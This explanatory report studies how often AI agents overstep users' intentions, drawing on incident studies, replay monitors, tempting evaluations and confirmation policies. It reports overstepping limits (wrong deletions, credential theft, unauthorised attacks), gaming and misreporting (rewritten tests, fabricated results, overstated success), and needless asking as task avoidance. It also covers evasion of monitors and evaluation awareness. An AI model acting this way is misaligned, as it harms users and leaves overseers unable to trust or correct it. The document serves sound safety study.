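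The experiment is weaker evidence about the assistants people actually use. The researchers deliberately collected bad tasks, whereas a normal training run mixes a smaller share of them with many sound ones, and no one knows how much exposure it takes to produce the effect. A model may also behave differently when another model simulates its environment. The comparison with public models supports the conclusion that the company's quality control is a major reason its products don't behave this way. That conclusion suits the company and may be true, but those products also went through many other kinds of training, and the comparison can't separate the effects.

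Anthropic suspects that leftover flaws in its training tasks contributed to the hacking incidents. Its later September review, which looked for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, gave this only limited support. The review found examples of biased reasoning in training runs, but they did not become more common as training went on, and the company could not identify a single root cause. More training aimed at good behaviour did reduce the biased reasoning. The review was about biased reasoning, so a faulty score might still have made the model more reckless.

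### How much of this is specification gaming?

The label fits some of these cases well. In the hacking tests, the stated goal was to retrieve a piece of data, with no rule about where to look for it. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the software on the real internet was "surely not the intended solution", and then published it. This is a clear example of a system following the wording of a goal over its purpose, although the model went on to argue that the internet wasn't real.

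In another of OpenAI's internal cases, GPT-5.6 Sol updated a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified. When the user challenged this, the model found that the script had been given the expected answer and had never done the calculation. The draft appeared to meet the request, much as the boat collected points without racing.

A broader argument for the label concerns training instead of any single action. If a developer scores models on finished tasks and leaves out harm to others, a model that works around restrictions scores well but defeats the purpose of the scoring. On this view, the assistant that splits a refund has learned to game its training, whether or not it is gaming the shop owner's request. Anthropic's experiment shows that models can learn to do this, at least when their training includes enough bad tasks.

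But the broader argument could be used to explain any failure, so it doesn't help much in preventing the next one. Someone could always say after a failure that the score was wrong, because training shapes nearly everything a model does and no score captures everything a developer wants. Anthropic says that cheating in training is not the only cause of the problems in its own incidents or in other companies'.

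Several of the best-known cases don't fit the narrower definition either. In the virtual machine case, the user named three machines and GPT-5.6 Sol acted on three others, so it didn't follow even the literal instruction. If context compaction dropped Yue's request to wait, as she suspected, her agent couldn't have exploited the wording of an instruction it no longer had.

The Philadelphia tip is harder to classify. It could count as gaming, because a false tip satisfies the wording of the model's task. But if the model was only producing example content, as Anthropic's account suggests, it did roughly what the task called for, and the main mistake was running the task on a live police website.

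The label matters mostly because it suggests where to look for a remedy. If an assistant sends two $40 refunds because training rewarded finished tasks, its developer should fix the training tasks and the scoring. That would not have helped Yue, whose harness needed a real confirmation step. It also would not have given GPT-5.6 Sol the location of the three missing machines, though it might have made the model more likely to ask.

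## How often do assistants overstep?

OpenAI counted "a handful" of cases in which GPT-5.6 deleted users' files, according to The Decoder. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many sessions gave the model the same access. A handful of deletions in ten thousand sessions would be alarming, but the same number in a hundred million might be a better record than people have when they type the commands themselves.

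News reports don't show how many tasks agents complete correctly, because routine successes, such as tidying a folder, don't get covered. They also miss many failures. If there are twice as many stories this year as last, agents may have become worse, or twice as many people may be using them.

### 290 reports of misused files

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected failures more systematically in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. They found 290 public reports of coding agents damaging, deleting or leaking files between February 2024 and March 2026, across 13 products. Of these, 205 are complaints on GitHub, and the others come from social media, product forums, blog posts and a US government database of security flaws. The researchers removed duplicates and any case where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

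In 158 of the 290 reports, somebody suffered confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate a way to attack an agent, and 83 describe a flaw without showing that it had hurt anyone. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand to work out their categories. They then had an AI agent label all 290, compared its labels with their own on those 100, and reviewed its output themselves.

In 42 percent of the incidents and attacks, the harm extended beyond the agent's project to system files, personal files or login credentials. Of the losses whose outcome the researchers could determine, 40 percent were at least partly permanent, and another 29 percent took substantial effort to repair.

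The remorseful confessions from Replit's and PocketOS's agents are unusual. In 68 percent of the reports that showed the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. It apologised in 21 percent and gave a false account in 11 percent, for example by making up test results.

Users noticed the harm immediately in 83 percent of the reports that covered detection. That figure is almost certainly too high for agents in general, because people don't report harm they never notice. In 8 percent, the victim never found out, and Zhong and colleagues know about those cases only because security researchers described them.

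The study also sorts the causes by who or what contributed. One report can have several.

| Contributor | Reports, out of 290 | Most common problem |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | An action that did not match what the user wanted (130) |
| Harness | 218 | A safeguard that failed (147) |
| User | 105 | Automatic approval switched on (80) |

In 50 reports, the model understood the task but did too much, which is the plainest form of overreach. One user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all the project's code. In 76 reports, the model pursued a different goal altogether. Some of these are specification gaming, in which agents rewrote tests so that faulty code would pass. Another 27 reports involve clumsy use of a tool, such as a badly quoted command that wiped a drive. Summer Yue's diagnosis looks more plausible given that 28 reports describe an instruction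 lost during context compaction. In 38 reports, the model ignored an instruction it still had.

The harness contributed to more reports than the model did, but the harness category is broad, covering both permission settings that were too loose and settings so strict that users turned them off. Zhong and colleagues also had a reason to look for such problems, because they had designed a file system to fix them. Still, the most common safeguard failure is specific and easy to check. In 77 reports, a rule covered the harness's own tools but not shell commands, so an agent that could not delete a file with those tools could delete it through the shell.

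Claude Code appears in 97 of the reports and Codex in 61. A product with more users and a public page for complaints will collect more of them, so the difference doesn't show that Claude Code is more dangerous. The study is good evidence about what goes wrong, but it has no count of successful sessions either, so it can't show how often assistants overstep.

### Replaying old sessions with a new model

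OpenAI can count the sessions that went well because its staff use its coding agents and the company keeps records of their work. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI used those records to estimate how the model would behave.

The researchers take a real session, remove the final turn, and have both the new model and GPT-5.5 redo it. An automated monitor grades each model's actions from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking or disabling a monitoring system. Level 4 covers actions that are part of a larger misaligned plan, and OpenAI had not seen any such actions from Sol.

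Another model makes up the response to each tool call, as in Anthropic's experiment with faulty training tasks. To keep the responses realistic, it can use a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier calls and their results, read-only connections to other services, and the record of what originally happened.

Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5 in these replays. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored its staff's actual use of Sol, where it also found the case of the wrong virtual machines, so the simulator is unlikely to have caused the increase. But in a separate replay of ChatGPT conversations, Sol misrepresented whether it had finished its work about 30 percent less often than GPT-5.5.

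After this rise, the rate fell with the next flagship model, Astra. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks with both Sol and Astra for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Sol received 73 flags at level 3 or above, about one in 740 tasks, and Astra received 34, about one in 1,600. If the two models were equally prone to such actions, a gap that wide would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries.

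Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret token from a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages as that service.

The simulated sessions, or replays, are fairly realistic. When OpenAI had a model pick the real session from a pair, it picked the replay about 42 percent of the time for both Sol and Astra; 50 percent would mean it could not tell them apart. Astra's reasoning showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6 percent of replays, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual, but Astra still had about 57 percent fewer level 3 flags than Sol when OpenAI excluded every task where either model had written down such a suspicion.

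A more serious problem with comparing the two models is that the monitor relies on their written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Astra may therefore have fewer flags partly because the monitor failed to recognise some of its actions. OpenAI expects highly destructive actions to be obvious even without the reasoning, so a fall in deletions is easier to believe than a fall in subtle cheating.

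The replays also cover only the last turn of each session, so they can't show whether a model would have caused trouble earlier. The tasks come from OpenAI's employees, who probably know better than most people what to tell a coding agent. OpenAI treats the results mainly as evidence about use inside the company.

### Tests built to tempt a model

Serious overreach is rare in ordinary work, so developers also test models in situations designed to make it likely. The scores from these tests make models easier to compare, but they don't measure how often customers will have a problem.

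In OpenAI's test of whether a model overwrites a user's work, GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 for avoiding overwrites and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83. If these scores are shares of attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 17 of every 100 attempts, about 40 percent more often than GPT-5.5, which failed in 12. Both models scored 0.44 when they also had to do the task correctly, so in more than half of the attempts they overwrote something or got the task wrong.

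OpenAI's tests of Astra cover more kinds of overreach. One set places agents in realistic office software, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, though each task can be completed safely. OpenAI ran this set with and without its confirmation policy, the rules on when to ask the user. Other tests start just after the agent is denied permission.

| What the agent did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
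|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome in office tasks, no confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Any unintended outcome in office tasks, with the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions, no policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Unauthorised transactions, with the policy | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Destructive actions, no policy | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Tried to get around a refusal by auto review | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way around a warning or access error | 64% | 19% |

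Astra did better in every row. OpenAI built the tests in the last two rows after Astra had finished training, so the model can't have trained on them. Astra still looked for a way around nearly one warning in five, though mostly when little was at stake.

These percentages depend heavily on how hard the testers made the situation. Sol made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 38 percent without the confirmation policy and 7.4 percent with it. In a different test two months earlier, OpenAI had given Sol 0.98 out of 1 for getting confirmation before financial transactions. None of these numbers shows how often Sol spends money without permission unless it is reported with the test conditions.

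OpenAI also took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, an academic hacking benchmark, and added a shortcut, a second copy of the target data on a server that the agent had no permission to attack. At its highest reasoning setting, Sol mounted a substantial attack on that server 55.4 percent of the time. Astra never did, and it solved 1.3 percent of the problems legitimately.

Astra did less well when the UK's AI Security Institute tested it in simulated hacking exercises where someone appeared to have left internet access on by accident. According to OpenAI's card, Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet. With a more explicit ban, it did so in 2 of 500.

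In an academic test of whether agents can recognise damage after it has happened, Zhong and colleagues gave agents 11 tasks in which a command had a hidden destructive side effect. The file system showed the agents what each command had changed. They noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks, but in the other three they took the changes to be part of the job. Eleven tasks are far too few to estimate a rate, but the three misses suggest that some harm is hard for a model to recognise even when it can see what changed.

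Anthropic's results are more mixed than OpenAI's. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an automated audit in which the model did slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5. It was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints, but somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not check. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after the hacking incidents. Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November, and Mowshowitz tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that this risk was still low.

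Newer models more often recognise such tests, which makes it harder to know what the tests measure. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic found signs in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1, that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how the model's behaviour changed as a result. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Astra for deception, thought the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence either way, partly because models can recognise tests.

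A model may behave better in a test because it suspects that someone is watching, or it may attack a simulated server because it has correctly worked out that nobody will get hurt. The UK institute has not yet established how far the second possibility explains its results for Astra.

### What a low rate adds up to

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 went beyond users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5, but added that "absolute rates remain low". That is true of serious actions, and it is somewhat reassuring. Most people who give an agent an ordinary task will get ordinary results, and a month of use without trouble is not just luck.

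The total number of serious cases also depends on how many sessions people run. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an assistant seriously oversteps once in 100,000 sessions and people run ten million sessions a day. That would produce 100 serious cases a day, or 36,500 a year. A programmer who starts 20 sessions every working day, about 5,000 a year, would have roughly a 5 percent chance of at least one serious case in a year.

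The monitor flagged Astra at level 3 or above in 0.063 percent of replayed tasks, about 60 times the invented rate. At that rate, ten million sessions a day would produce 6,300 flags. The actual number could be different because customers' tasks differ from those of OpenAI's staff, and a flagged action may do no damage.

The reported rate also depends on what counts as one case. Anthropic says the incidents its monitoring caught with Mythos 5.1, such as working around a safety filter, occurred in fewer than 0.01 percent of completions. A completion is normally a single output from the model, and an agent can produce hundreds in one session. If each session has 100 completions and the incidents are spread evenly, 0.01 percent of completions is close to 1 percent of sessions. The true share of sessions may be much lower, since 0.01 percent is an upper limit and the incidents could be concentrated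 in a few sessions.

Rare failures are also hard to find before release. If a failure occurs in one in 100,000 tasks, a replay of 54,218 tasks will more likely than not miss it. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is no higher than that, testers would need about 300,000 sessions without a failure. At the same confidence level, 500 runs without a failure rule out only rates above about 0.6 percent.

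An average can hide large differences between users. The rate is probably higher for people who give an assistant full access and long, difficult tasks, while an assistant that can only read a calendar poses little risk. The replays compare one model with another, so they do not show whether an agent oversteps more or less than a person doing the same work.

"Low" also describes only the rate of serious cases. The monitor flagged 13.62 percent of Astra's tasks at level 1 or 2, down from 19.46 percent for Sol. OpenAI's examples of low-severity behaviour are overstating confidence and overstating success. Each instance may be trivial, but such overstatements make it harder for a user who relies on the agent's account of its work to notice when something serious has happened.

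### Do better models overstep less?

Models have become more capable with each of these releases, but their tendency to overstep rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and then fell by about half with Astra. OpenAI credits the improvement to changes throughout Astra's training, from the data to the grading. That fits the results of Anthropic's experiment with faulty training tasks.

More capable models do not always overstep less. Within the GPT-5.6 family, Sol is the most capable model, followed by Terra and then Luna, and they ranked in the same order at avoiding overwrites. But in the office tests without the confirmation policy, Terra had the lowest rate of unintended outcomes, at 13.5 percent, compared with 18.8 percent for Sol and 19.7 percent for Luna. One possible explanation is that a more capable model makes fewer clumsy mistakes but finds more ways around obstacles.

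A model that oversteps less often can still do more harm in total. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's concerns about Claude Mythos Preview, describes the model as both the best aligned the company had released and the one that posed the greatest alignment risk. A more capable model can do more damage when it goes wrong, and its methods are harder to follow. People also have more reason to leave it unsupervised. If a new model oversteps half as often per task but users give it three times as many tasks, the number of incidents rises by half.

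Counting incidents also gives equal weight to very different actions. In one of the simulated cases flagged at level 3, a user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper that would watch for failing code checks, fix the tests and merge the results when certain conditions were met. According to OpenAI, Astra gave the helper every available action in the connected chat, code and task systems, turned off approval for individual actions, and scheduled it to run. In a real deployment, the helper would have started every hour with permissions the user had never agreed to give it.

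## When should an assistant stop and ask?

Astra could have avoided the trouble with the hourly helper by asking the user whether the helper should have every available permission. Answering would have taken a few seconds. If Astra had also asked before reading each file, the user would probably have stopped paying attention to its questions.

In general, an assistant should ask before acting when a mistake would be serious and hard to undo, and the user has a fair chance of spotting it. Otherwise, it should continue without asking.

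### A rule for asking

If an assistant acts without asking, the expected loss is p × L, where p is the chance that the user does not want the action and L is the loss if the action is unwanted and nobody can undo it. For example, a 1 percent chance of losing $5,000 is an expected loss of $50.

If the assistant asks, the interruption has a cost, c, whether or not anything is wrong. When the action is unwanted, the user notices and stops it with probability d. The rest of the time the user approves it anyway and the loss happens as before. The average cost of asking is therefore c + p × (1 − d) × L, and asking is the cheaper choice when

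c + p × (1 − d) × L < p × L,

which simplifies to

p × d × L > c.

The left side is the average loss that asking prevents, and the right side is the loss that asking causes. The following two cases use invented numbers.

| | Deleting a customer table | Renaming a scratch file |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the action is unwanted (p) | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Loss if nobody can undo it (L) | $5,000 | $2 |
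| Chance that the user notices (d) | 1 | 1 |
| Loss prevented by asking (p × d × L) | $50 | $0.002 |
| Cost of the interruption (c) | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Should the assistant ask? | Yes | No |
| Asking pays if p is above | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 4 |

The benefit of asking is 100 times the burden for the customer table, but only 1/250 of the burden for the scratch file. These gaps are so wide that the estimates could be badly wrong without changing either answer.

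Both cases assume that the user always notices a problem. If the user noticed only one unwanted deletion in 50, asking would still be worthwhile, since it would prevent $1 of expected loss at a cost of 50 cents. But it would be a poor safeguard, because the other $49 of expected loss would remain.

The rule leaves out the loss when a user refuses something they would have wanted. It also treats c as fixed, but c depends heavily on where the user is. Someone at the keyboard can answer in seconds. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, its browser agent can keep working after the user closes the computer, and pauses when it needs confirmation. If it pauses at one in the morning, work may stop until the user wakes up.

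### Why undoing matters more than difficulty

An assistant needs to consider more than the difficulty of each part of a task when deciding whether to ask about it or do it alone. Difficulty mainly affects p, the chance of a mistake, and a likely mistake may not matter much.

Suppose an agent rewrites a complicated program in a separate copy, and there is a 20 percent chance that the user will reject the result. Throwing the copy away would cost $1 of the user's time, so the expected loss is 20 cents and the agent should go ahead without asking. A one-line email is far easier to send, but if there is one chance in a thousand that it makes a promise costing $5,000, the expected loss is $5 and the agent should ask first.

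The loss from a mistake (L) also varies much more than the probability of one (p). An agent that is wrong half the time is 50 times as error-prone as one that is wrong once in a hundred, but the customer table is worth 2,500 times as much as the scratch file.

A good backup can change whether the assistant should ask, even if the model is no better. If someone could restore the customer table with $20 of work, the expected loss would fall from $50 to 20 cents, and the assistant could go ahead, but only if it knew that the backup existed and worked. PocketOS found that the same deletion can be recoverable by one route and permanent by another, so an agent can't work out L from the word "delete".

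### Where the rule is hard to apply

An agent doesn't know the probability that it is wrong, and its guess is likely to be worst when it matters most. When GPT-5.6 Sol could not find the virtual machines it was supposed to delete, it substituted others and deleted those. An agent is most dangerous when it has misunderstood the task and is confident anyway. If it recognises a high chance of error, it has already avoided part of the problem.

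An assistant doesn't need a good estimate of p to decide whether to ask before the most damaging actions. It should ask before deleting the customer table if p is above 1 in 10,000, and few agents could credibly claim to be more reliable than that. This is a reason for fixed rules such as "always ask before deleting customer data", which apply however confident the model is. Under such rules the assistant will ask some needless questions, and the rules work only if something recognises that the action falls under them.

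Harm to other people is harder to handle. L should include their losses, but the assistant asks the user, who may not care about those losses. For the people who asked Grok for altered pictures of women, d was close to zero, and Grok should have refused. A question might have helped in the gym case, because Andrew tried to reverse the removal once he knew about it.

Small steps can also add up to something no one would have approved. Suppose an agent plans to send 300 emails, each with an expected loss of 10 cents. No single email justifies an interruption that costs 50 cents, but together they carry an expected loss of $30, so the agent should ask once about the whole batch. Likewise, an assistant that would split an $80 refund in two to stay under a $50 limit should ask about the full $80.

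OpenAI looked for this kind of drift in dots, the always-on agents it launched in September 2026, which run on Astra. Each test began with one task and ended with another, with five or ten related tasks in between. What the agent was allowed to do often changed along the way without the user saying so, and the agent had to infer the new limits from business records and earlier decisions. Moderate violations, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one or editing a shared document, occurred in 8.6 percent of runs with five tasks in between and 19.7 percent of runs with ten.

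OpenAI saw no severe violations in these tests and points out that a reasonable user might not strongly object to the moderate ones. Few people would want the agent to ask about each one. But someone who leaves an agent running for months gives it far more than twelve tasks, so it might be worth having the agent stop occasionally to check what it is still allowed to do.

### From the 2023 white paper to current policies

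This principle predates most of these products. Shavit and colleagues wrote their white paper on governing agents in 2023, when GPT-4 could complete only a limited range of real-world tasks. They argued that some decisions, such as making a large, irreversible payment, may be too important to delegate if there is "even a small chance" of getting them wrong. In the terms used here, L is so large that even a tiny p justifies asking.

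The paper also considered what an agent should assume when it doesn't ask. One suggested default was "users prefer if I don't spend their money". An agent that followed it would not have bought Fowler's eggs. Another was to choose the least disruptive action that still achieves the goal, such as moving an email to the trash instead of deleting it permanently.

Shavit and colleagues also saw the weaknesses of asking. A user with many decisions to approve has to make each one quickly, and may not know enough to understand it. Frequent questions make a product tiresome, and the answers may reveal private information. The paper left two questions that are still open: whether some actions, such as signing contracts, should always need approval, and whether a minimum review time would keep approvals from becoming a "rubber stamp".

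OpenAI later turned parts of this into training and product rules. In 2025 it gave a new version of Operator extra training data to teach it the company's "decision boundaries on confirmations and refusals". That July, OpenAI promised in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* that Operator's successor would ask permission before "actions of consequence", a phrase that leaves a lot to the model's judgement.

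The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, takes a broader approach. The October 2025 version lists controlling side effects, expressing uncertainty and staying within bounds among the ways to reduce the impact of a model's errors (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, describes agents that fill in missing details on their own while "carefully controlling real-world side effects". This is close to the rule above, since it lets an agent guess freely as long as wrong guesses do little harm.

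### What do current products ask about?

The companies mostly agree on which actions are risky, but they differ in how firmly they promise that their assistants will stop and ask, and in how much of this checking the user can switch off.

OpenAI has withdrawn ChatGPT agent. Its help page *ChatGPT agent*, updated in August 2026, directs people to ChatGPT Work instead. The page still advises against open-ended requests such as "Check my email and handle everything", which is almost what the shop owner typed.

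According to a page OpenAI updated in October 2026, ChatGPT Work's cloud browser asks before taking actions that could be hard to reverse or that commit the user to something, such as a booking or a payment. Permission to visit a website is a separate setting, so a user who lets ChatGPT open an airline's site should still be asked before it buys a ticket. OpenAI's undated *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* gives a more concrete list for the desktop browser, which asks before sharing personal information, buying things, deleting data, changing account permissions or sending messages.

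Users have more control when ChatGPT works through a connected app, such as email. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, updated in late August 2026, describes four settings. ChatGPT can ask before everything, ask only before making changes, approve low-risk actions itself, or carry out all supported actions without asking. OpenAI warns that the last setting is riskier and doesn't offer it as a default for a whole account, but it may be available for a single app. If the shop owner chose it for email, ChatGPT could send the refund promise without asking.

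Anthropic's browser extension bans some actions and restricts others less strictly. According to Anthropic's undated *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, Claude may not buy anything, create accounts or permanently delete files or emails, whatever the user's settings. A ban makes sense when too much risk would remain even if the assistant asked first, but this one also prevents Claude from making purchases for the user.

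Sending a message is on neither the guide's list of banned actions nor its list of actions that always need permission. Whether Claude asks first depends on which of three modes the user chooses. In the manual mode, the user approves a plan and Claude works independently within it, but checks again before certain sensitive steps. In the automatic mode, Claude reviews its own actions for safety, blocks some and asks about others. Anthropic advises users to "stay close" in this mode when money, important files or messages sent in their name are involved. In the third mode, Claude doesn't pause to ask, and its actions aren't checked automatically. However, Anthropic also says that three things require explicit permission in every mode, including entering sensitive information into a website. The guide doesn't explain how this fits with a mode in which Claude doesn't pause to ask, so a cautious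 user should assume that Claude may not ask in that mode.

Google's promises are weaker. *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* says that Gemini "may ask" the user to take over for the final step of a payment, and "aims to ask" before it sends communications, changes the user's data or submits a web form. Including forms is useful because the false tip to the Philadelphia police was submitted through one, and none of the other companies' lists mentions them.

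| Product | Buying | Sending a message | Deleting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT cloud browser | Asks | Asks if it is hard to reverse or creates a commitment | Asks if it is hard to reverse |
| ChatGPT desktop browser | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Claude in Chrome | Banned | Depends on the mode | Permanent deletion banned |
| Gemini in Chrome | May hand the final step to the user | Aims to ask | Aims to ask before changing data |

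Chrome uses two different checks, according to a Google explanation quoted by the technology site 9to5Google. Before the agent visits a banking or medical site, software compares the address with a list, so this check doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Before making a purchase or sending a message, the agent "will try to pause". That cautious wording is probably the more accurate description of how all these products work, since Operator was also supposed to pause before a purchase and at least once did not.

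Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* lists placing an order without the user's confirmation among the risks of using Gemini on Android phones. Google also tells Chrome users that they are responsible for what Gemini does, including unexpected purchases, although a help page can't determine who is legally bound.

Google promised in May that Gemini Spark, its agent for longer tasks, would not automatically take "high-stakes actions like spending money or sending emails," according to *Gemini Spark is a 'proactive' AI agent to manage your Gmail* (Brown, 2026). In *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps*, Google advises people not to schedule tasks they consider sensitive, because Gemini can make mistakes. Google says Spark asks for confirmation before every task that involves web browsing, but a user who approves a task at the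 start hasn't seen the particular purchase or message that will result.

Voice assistants raised the same question before they ran on large language models. In 2022 Apple added an iPhone option that lets Siri send dictated messages without confirmation, and Amazon has long let Alexa owners require a spoken code for purchases. Those settings predate Alexa+ and the current Siri, so they are a poor guide to what either assistant requires now.

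### Do models ask when they should?

OpenAI tests whether its models ask for confirmation while operating a computer. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 for financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes communication and 0.93 for other cases. If these are shares of tests passed, Sol failed to ask properly in about one in 50 of the transaction tests and one in 14 of the other cases.

The scores have hardly changed across several generations. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 1.00, 1.00 and 0.94. Either the models are about as good at this as they will get, or the test has become too easy to show much difference between them.

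The office tests in OpenAI's report on Astra are harder. The company ran them with and without its confirmation policy, which worked much better for purchases than for messages.

| Model | Unauthorised transactions, without and with the policy | Unauthorised outside messages, without and with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% → 5.3% | 15.6% → 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24.6% → 4.6% | 10.6% → 6.6% |
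| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% → 7.4% | 12.9% → 8.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% → 4.3% | 1.7% → 1.4% |

For the three GPT-5.6 models, the policy prevented more than 80 percent of the unauthorised transactions but only about a third to a half of the unauthorised messages. This is probably because a payment is easy to recognise, whereas whether an email needs approval depends on what it says and who receives it. With the policy, Terra did almost as well as Astra on transactions, so clear written rules can make up for much of a model's poor judgement about money, but they help less with messages like the shop owner's refund email.

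When it launched Astra, OpenAI also reported that extra confirmation and automated review improved both Astra's and Sol's results on its computer-use safety benchmark. The result combines the two measures, so it doesn't show how much the extra confirmation contributed.

An agent should also notice when permission has ended. In another of OpenAI's tests, conditions changed halfway through a task, for instance when someone withdrew the agent's permission. Dots responded correctly in 45 of 49 cases, including all 17 in which the change of permission was explicit. The four failures all involved some ambiguity about what was still allowed. The test was small, but it fits the general pattern that models follow stated limits better than limits they have to infer.

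Some users tell an agent never to ask, as the operator of MJ Rathbun repeatedly did. When people tried to make dots misbehave, OpenAI found weaknesses in how the agents sought confirmation, and it revised the policy. It reports that the revision reduced these problems in the situations it retested, even when the user had told the agent never to ask permission. Asking anyway is less respectful of the user's wishes, but it seems right where other people could be harmed. A user can reasonably accept a risk to their own files, but not on behalf of someone else, such as Scott Shambaugh.

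### The cost of asking too often

If companies made their agents ask before every action, some users would be safer. But people who find constant approval requests tedious turn them off, so an agent that asks too often can end up never asking some users at all.

Needless asking is also a failure, so OpenAI classes it as task avoidance. An assistant told to rename a file that replies "Would you like me to rename it?" looks careful but has done none of the work. OpenAI's test for this behaviour doesn't show how often the models do it.

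That number matters because an assistant could get a perfect score for asking when necessary by asking before every action. Judging a model's confirmations properly requires measuring both how often it fails to ask when it should and how often it asks when it shouldn't.

Needless questions can outnumber useful ones even when an agent asks them at a low rate. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in a day and should ask about 10 of them. If it asks about roughly 98 percent of those 10 and 5 percent of the other 990, the user gets about 59 questions, about 49 of them needless. At 50 cents each, the needless ones cost about $25 a day.

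Needless questions may do more harm by leading the user to stop reading them than by taking up time. Suppose a fresh user would notice an unwanted deletion of the customer table 90 percent of the time, but a user worn down by needless questions would notice it only half the time. The question would then prevent a loss of $25 instead of $45. That $20 difference equals the cost of 40 interruptions, and it comes on top of the time the user has already spent answering.

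This is an argument for asking fewer and better questions. Claude's manual mode gathers several decisions into one plan, which the user can read before leaving the computer. But the user approves the plan before the agent has run into anything unexpected. If the agent then finds that the plan won't work, it should ask again and explain what has changed. If GPT-5.6 Sol had asked whether to delete three other virtual machines instead, its user would almost certainly have said no.

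## Do people catch a bad action when asked to approve it?

In 2018 an Amazon Echo, a speaker that runs the voice assistant Alexa, recorded a couple in Portland, Oregon, talking about hardwood floors and sent the recording to one of the husband's employees. The couple found out when the employee phoned and told them to unplug their devices.

Alexa asked for confirmation before it sent a couple's conversation to one of their contacts, according to Amazon's explanation in WHYY's *Amazon Echo recorded and sent couple’s conversation*. The speaker woke up because a word in the conversation sounded like "Alexa", and it then heard what it took to be a request to send a message. It asked aloud, "To whom?" and matched something the couple said to a name in their contacts. It then asked whether that name was right, and "interpreted background conversation as 'right'".

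The software waited for a yes before sending anything, but nobody had knowingly given one. Software is less likely to misinterpret a click on "Approve" than a word spoken across a room, but a person can click without reading the request.

### A planted command and 1,053 testers

Anthropic measured how often people catch a bad request and published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission prompts.

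Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused the command. Anthropic also gave the commands to auto mode, the Claude Code feature in which a second model, instead of the user, reviews actions. Auto mode blocked 937 (89 percent), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only six that auto mode allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone.

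Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, in which people who have seen many prompts start approving them without reading. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Some of the drop could arise because people who never read prompts reach the fiftieth sooner. Anthropic does not report whether the vendor chose at random when each planted command appeared.

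Fatigue within the session also can't explain most of the misses, because testers who had seen few prompts still approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands. They may have picked up the habit of approving prompts in their ordinary work, or they may not have understood what they were reading.

### What users approve in practice

Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to the same article. (Anthropic had put the figure at 93 percent in March.) That rate alone doesn't prove that nobody reads the prompts, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent if one command in a thousand were dangerous. The planted command is better evidence because everyone agrees on what the right answer was.

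When Claude presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39 percent of the time. Plans are written in ordinary language and are far less frequent, so people probably read them. But users may also reject a safe plan because they would rather do the job another way. The 39 percent rejection rate therefore shows that users will push back on an agent, but not that they would notice a dangerous step partway through a plan.

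Many users have stopped seeing most of the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and Anthropic considers many of these rules broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed altogether.

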